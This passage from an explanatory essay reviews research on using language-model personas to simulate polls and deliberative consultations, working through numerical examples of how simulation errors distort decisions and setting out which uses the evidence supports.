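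Decisions that someone has based on simulated values are harder to find. Wali and Tayyab (2026) write in *Before You Poll with LLMs* that polling personas is "entering academic and commercial use". The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs public consultations on AI, writes in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* that organizations increasingly use general-purpose models to simulate populations or test policies. Neither source names an organization that does so. The public input that CIP has organized came from real people. Its *Alignment Assemblies* describes a consultation for Taiwan's digital ministry and a project in which about a thousand Americans helped write a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic used to train a model.

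### From a wrong estimate to a wrong decision

Suppose half of a country's people live in cities and half in the countryside, and 70 percent of city residents and 55 percent of rural residents approve of a climate policy. The table shows how different errors in a simulation would affect these figures.

| | City | Rural | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real approval | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Gap tripled | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
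| Every persona gives its group's most likely answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both errors | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the simulation triples the gap between the groups but keeps the same average, it gets total support right but no longer shows a rural majority. A government that requires a majority in both groups would then drop a policy that both support, while one that looks only at the total would still decide correctly. The simulated rural majority disappears once the gap passes 25 points, an exaggeration of only 1.67 times. Chen and colleagues found typical exaggerations of 1.3 to 4.7 times, depending on the model.

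This error is larger for small groups. If only a fifth of people were rural, real overall approval would be 67 percent. Tripling each group's distance from that figure would raise city approval from 70 to 76 percent but cut rural approval from 55 to 31 percent.

In the third row, every persona gives its group's most likely answer. The policy appears to have unanimous support, and 37.5 percent of people have a persona that votes against their own view. If the model also exaggerates the gap between the groups, their votes cancel out, and a policy with clear majority support ends in a tie.

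A simulation can also hide a real conflict. If approval were 80 percent in cities and 45 percent in the countryside, a simulation that halved the gap would show 71 and 54 percent. The government would then believe it had rural support for a policy that most rural people oppose.

Averages also don't show how strongly people object. Suppose a group rates a proposed rule for a chatbot on a seven-point scale, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 gives a 2 or lower. In a simulation with the right average but half the standard deviation, only about one persona in 32,000 would do so. A developer looking for people whom the rule would seriously offend would conclude there were almost none.

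Small simulated panels also lose their dissenters. If 30 percent of a group disagree with the majority, a panel of twelve randomly chosen members will include at least one dissenter almost 99 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of personas disagree, a panel of twelve will include at least one dissenter 46 percent of the time, and otherwise no one on the panel will object.

Simulating more people doesn't solve any of these problems, because the personas share the model's bias. It can even make the result more misleading by shrinking the margin of error. With 5,000 rural personas, a pollster would report 40 percent approval with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, although the real figure is 55 percent. Combining several models helps only if their errors differ, and Neumann and colleagues warn that related models may share too much training data for their errors to differ.

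### Three checks before paying for a survey

Comparing a simulation with real answers costs money, so Neumann and colleagues designed three checks that need little or no human data. The "early-stage deliberation" in their title refers to an organization deciding whether to simulate opinions at all, not to a debate between personas. The researchers had models rate how much each of 160 claims would harm particular groups if it were false. Fact-checkers could use these ratings to choose what to check first. The models answered as men, as women, and from an average or neutral point of view.

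1. **Consistency.** The average person's rating should lie between the men's and the women's. Only 20 percent of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed.
2. **Stability.** Minor updates to a model shouldn't change the answers much. Between the first and third versions of GPT-3.5, male personas' ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points and female personas' by 0.50.
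3. **Expectations.** Men and women should agree about claims such as "A circle is round" and differ about abortion. None of the seven models and versions met both expectations.

Given the stability result, a company that repeats its simulated survey every year could easily mistake a change in the software for a change in people's views. It might report, for example, that men had become much more concerned about racist claims.

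The consistency check requires an average person's rating to fall between women's and men's ratings, so even a small error can fail it. If women rate a claim 4.1 and men rate it 4.0, an average person's rating of 4.3 fails, although it is only 0.2 points too high. Some models produced very small gender differences, which left little room between the two ratings. A model could also fail the check because it interpreted "neutral" as impartial, although the researchers tried four wordings to reduce that risk.

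The third check pointed to errors that real answers later confirmed. The GPT-3.5 versions, which showed a gender difference even for claims like the one about circles, also exaggerated the difference on subjects such as entertainment. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no gender difference on abortion, understating the real difference by 0.89 points.

The models in this study are now old, but the checks apply to any model. Failing them is a good reason to stop, but passing them proves little, because the simulation that triples the gap between city and rural residents could pass all three. Its overall average lies between the two groups, it could give the same answer every time, and it correctly shows rural residents as less supportive.

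### Whether personas change their minds as people do

Many consultations give people information and time to discuss it before asking for their views. A deliberative poll surveys a group before and after this process. In one such poll, America in One Room, 526 registered voters read balanced briefings and discussed immigration, health care and other issues in 2019. Wali and Tayyab created a persona for each voter from 13 details, such as party, age and income. Five models answered as these personas before and after reading the briefings.

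The clearest failures were on five questions about "those people" (the opposing party), such as whether they are thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number means more hostility. The researchers used all 526 personas for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and 100 for each of the other models.

| | Change after the briefings |
| --- | --- |
| People | −0.21 |
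| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

A government using GPT-5.1 might conclude that public deliberation makes people more hostile and decide against it. With Gemini, it would expect a benefit more than six times as large as the real one. Averaging all five models gives a change of −0.66, which is in the right direction but about three times too large.

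Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. Their best evidence is a test that replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's personas then became less hostile, so the political content of the briefings must have caused the earlier increase in hostility. But both GPT-5.1 and Gemini changed by −0.75 after the irrelevant articles, more than three times as much as people changed after deliberating. Much of what looks like persuasion may therefore be a reaction to extra text in the prompt.

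The wording of the questions also mattered. Gemini's change shrank to −0.34, fairly close to the human figure, when the researchers named the opposing party instead of writing "those people" and left out independents. GPT-5.1's personas still became more hostile, by 0.24. The comparison with people is imperfect because the voters took part in moderated discussions and questioned experts, while the personas only read. Letting personas see each other's answers improved GPT-5.1's results but increased Gemini's overreaction from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

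Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, and had personas debate in groups of six. They began with 640 Korean personas and eight policy questions from national surveys. GPT-6-sol's personas missed the real approval figures for demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. When one group was more supportive than another in the survey, the personas reversed the difference (51 of 110 comparisons) about as often as they reproduced it (49 of 110).

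The personas were also far too alike. The researchers gave them the original questionnaire, which asks for a first and second choice from a list. Two personas of the same sex and region, and of similar age and education, picked the same pair 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way.

Between 35 and 50 percent of the personas changed sides during the debates. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because for five of the six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place when the personas spoke without seeing what anyone else had said. Ratings of the conversations didn't reveal this problem. Two other models, acting as judges, found the debates respectful and responsive, and rated debates in which nobody changed sides about as highly. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained personas on real court hearings,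 school board meetings and council sessions, and people often had trouble distinguishing simulated excerpts from real ones, so a realistic transcript is poor evidence that the opinions in it are realistic.

Jang and colleagues then simulated a decision with a known outcome. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0 to 59.3 percent after they studied the issue, and was 59.2 percent after a three-day session. The panel recommended resuming. The researchers built 498 personas from the survey records of real respondents. Before the personas received any information, 29 to 89 percent of them supported resuming, depending on the model. After the simulated debate, support was between 31 and 49 percent, so the personas favored stopping under all six models.

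The personas were based on only five facts about each respondent, and their short debate was much less than a three-day session with experts, so better personas might give more accurate results. But all six models, which came from several developers, produced the same wrong answer, so a government that consulted all of them as a precaution would only have become more confident in it. When asked directly, the models correctly reported what the panel had decided, but their personas' answers didn't reflect this.

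### Being represented and being asked

Even if a simulation correctly predicted that 55 percent of rural residents approve of a policy, one could still object that nobody asked them. Similarly, a friend who knows exactly what price someone would accept for their car still needs that person's permission to sell it. People who are asked can refuse to answer, complain that the question is misleading, agree only under certain conditions, or change their minds later and say so. A persona can produce text that does any of these things, but the person it represents hasn't objected to anything or changed their mind.

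Accountability is part of the same objection. Leike concedes that people wouldn't really take part in a simulated assembly, that most wouldn't understand how it worked, and that nobody could be blamed for a bad decision because no human made it. Jarrett and colleagues present digital representatives as a tool for simulation and advise against using them to replace human accountability.

Defenders of simulated consultations can reply that real ones leave most people out too. Few people sit in a citizens' assembly, and a simulated assembly could include kinds of people whom the organizers of a real one failed to recruit. Online platforms that collect votes on short statements reach many people but capture little of their reasoning, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which reports on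 the constitution written with public input, acknowledges that participants saw no examples of model behavior. The project also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, which may be the hardest question about values.

These are good reasons to improve consultations, but personas are a doubtful way to fill the gaps. Toubia (2025) found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Consultations often struggle to reach people with less education and money, for whom the twins were less accurate. Using personas in their place can also make the group look complete, hiding an absence that would otherwise be visible.

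Another reply is that officials already guess what people want. Retired officers badly misjudged what soldiers thought about gay and lesbian colleagues, and in some tests a model's estimate of a group's views was more accurate than a person's. If the alternative is an official's unaided guess, consulting a model doesn't reduce anyone's say and may improve the decision. This reply is strongest for the many small questions that nobody would hold a consultation about. It doesn't justify presenting the result as public opinion, and an official who guesses badly can at least be questioned and dismissed.

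Some people might also agree to let a model represent them. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 37 percent of participants in its international dialogues thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government. Thinking that AI could decide well is different from authorizing it to. Still, the objection is much weaker if someone has chosen a digital representative, can read what it says and can overrule it, none of which is true of a persona built from a stranger's age, sex and party.

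### Which uses the evidence supports

The safest uses are those in which people will check the result anyway.

| Use | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| Looking for arguments, missing options and confusing questions before a consultation | No human sample needed |
| Letting organizers rehearse a discussion | No human sample needed |
| Informing a minor decision that an official would otherwise make by guessing | Acceptable if the official treats the answer as a guess |
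| Estimating a group's approval or comparing groups | Needs a human sample from each group |
| Labeling training data with people's preferences | Needs some human labels |
| Speaking for an individual in a group decision | Needs that person's consent and review |
| Predicting how a debate would change opinions | Ruled out for the models tested so far |
| Showing that a group consents or that nobody objects | Ruled out |
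| Replacing a vote or a public consultation | Ruled out |

Jang and colleagues also recommend simulated debates as a source of arguments. Their personas gave reasons for both sides, and the number of distinct reasons nearly doubled during a debate. The researchers had no real people's arguments to compare these with, so organizers can't assume the list is complete. A missing argument does limited harm in a rehearsal, because real participants can still raise it.

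A pollster can use a human sample to correct a simulation as well as test it. Suppose 40 percent of 5,000 rural personas approve of the climate policy. The pollster then surveys 200 real rural residents, and 56 percent approve, compared with 41 percent of the personas modeled on those residents. The personas understate approval by 15 points, so the corrected estimate is 40 + 15 = 55 percent. The pollster has to do this separately for each group, because the national total is already right and would show no error to correct.

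The correction removes the bias on average, but it saves little money. The 200 residents alone would give a margin of error of about 7 points. If the personas' answers were unrelated to the real people's, the simple correction above would increase this to about 10. More advanced methods avoid this loss of precision by giving a poor simulation less weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. Another project gained at most 14 percent.

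Skipping the correction is risky even when a model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly. Because its mistakes were related to what the researchers were studying, their estimate was off by about 30 percent, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

Collecting human answers helps most where the simulation is inaccurate. Ding and colleagues compared AI systems trained entirely on simulated preferences with systems trained entirely on real ones. Using human labels for 20 percent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the average gap in how well the two predicted people's preferences. Their method prioritized a chosen group and people whom the simulators represented poorly. Developers need some human data to identify those people.

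Any test should also cover disagreement within groups. CIP is piloting a test that gives a model some of a group's real answers and asks it to predict what share of the group will choose each option on a new question. For simulated debates, Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real deliberative poll first and rejecting any model that changes its answers in the wrong direction.

Better accuracy could move some of these uses up the table, including predicting how a debate would change opinions. It wouldn't move votes and public consultations up, because they exist partly to let people decide for themselves.
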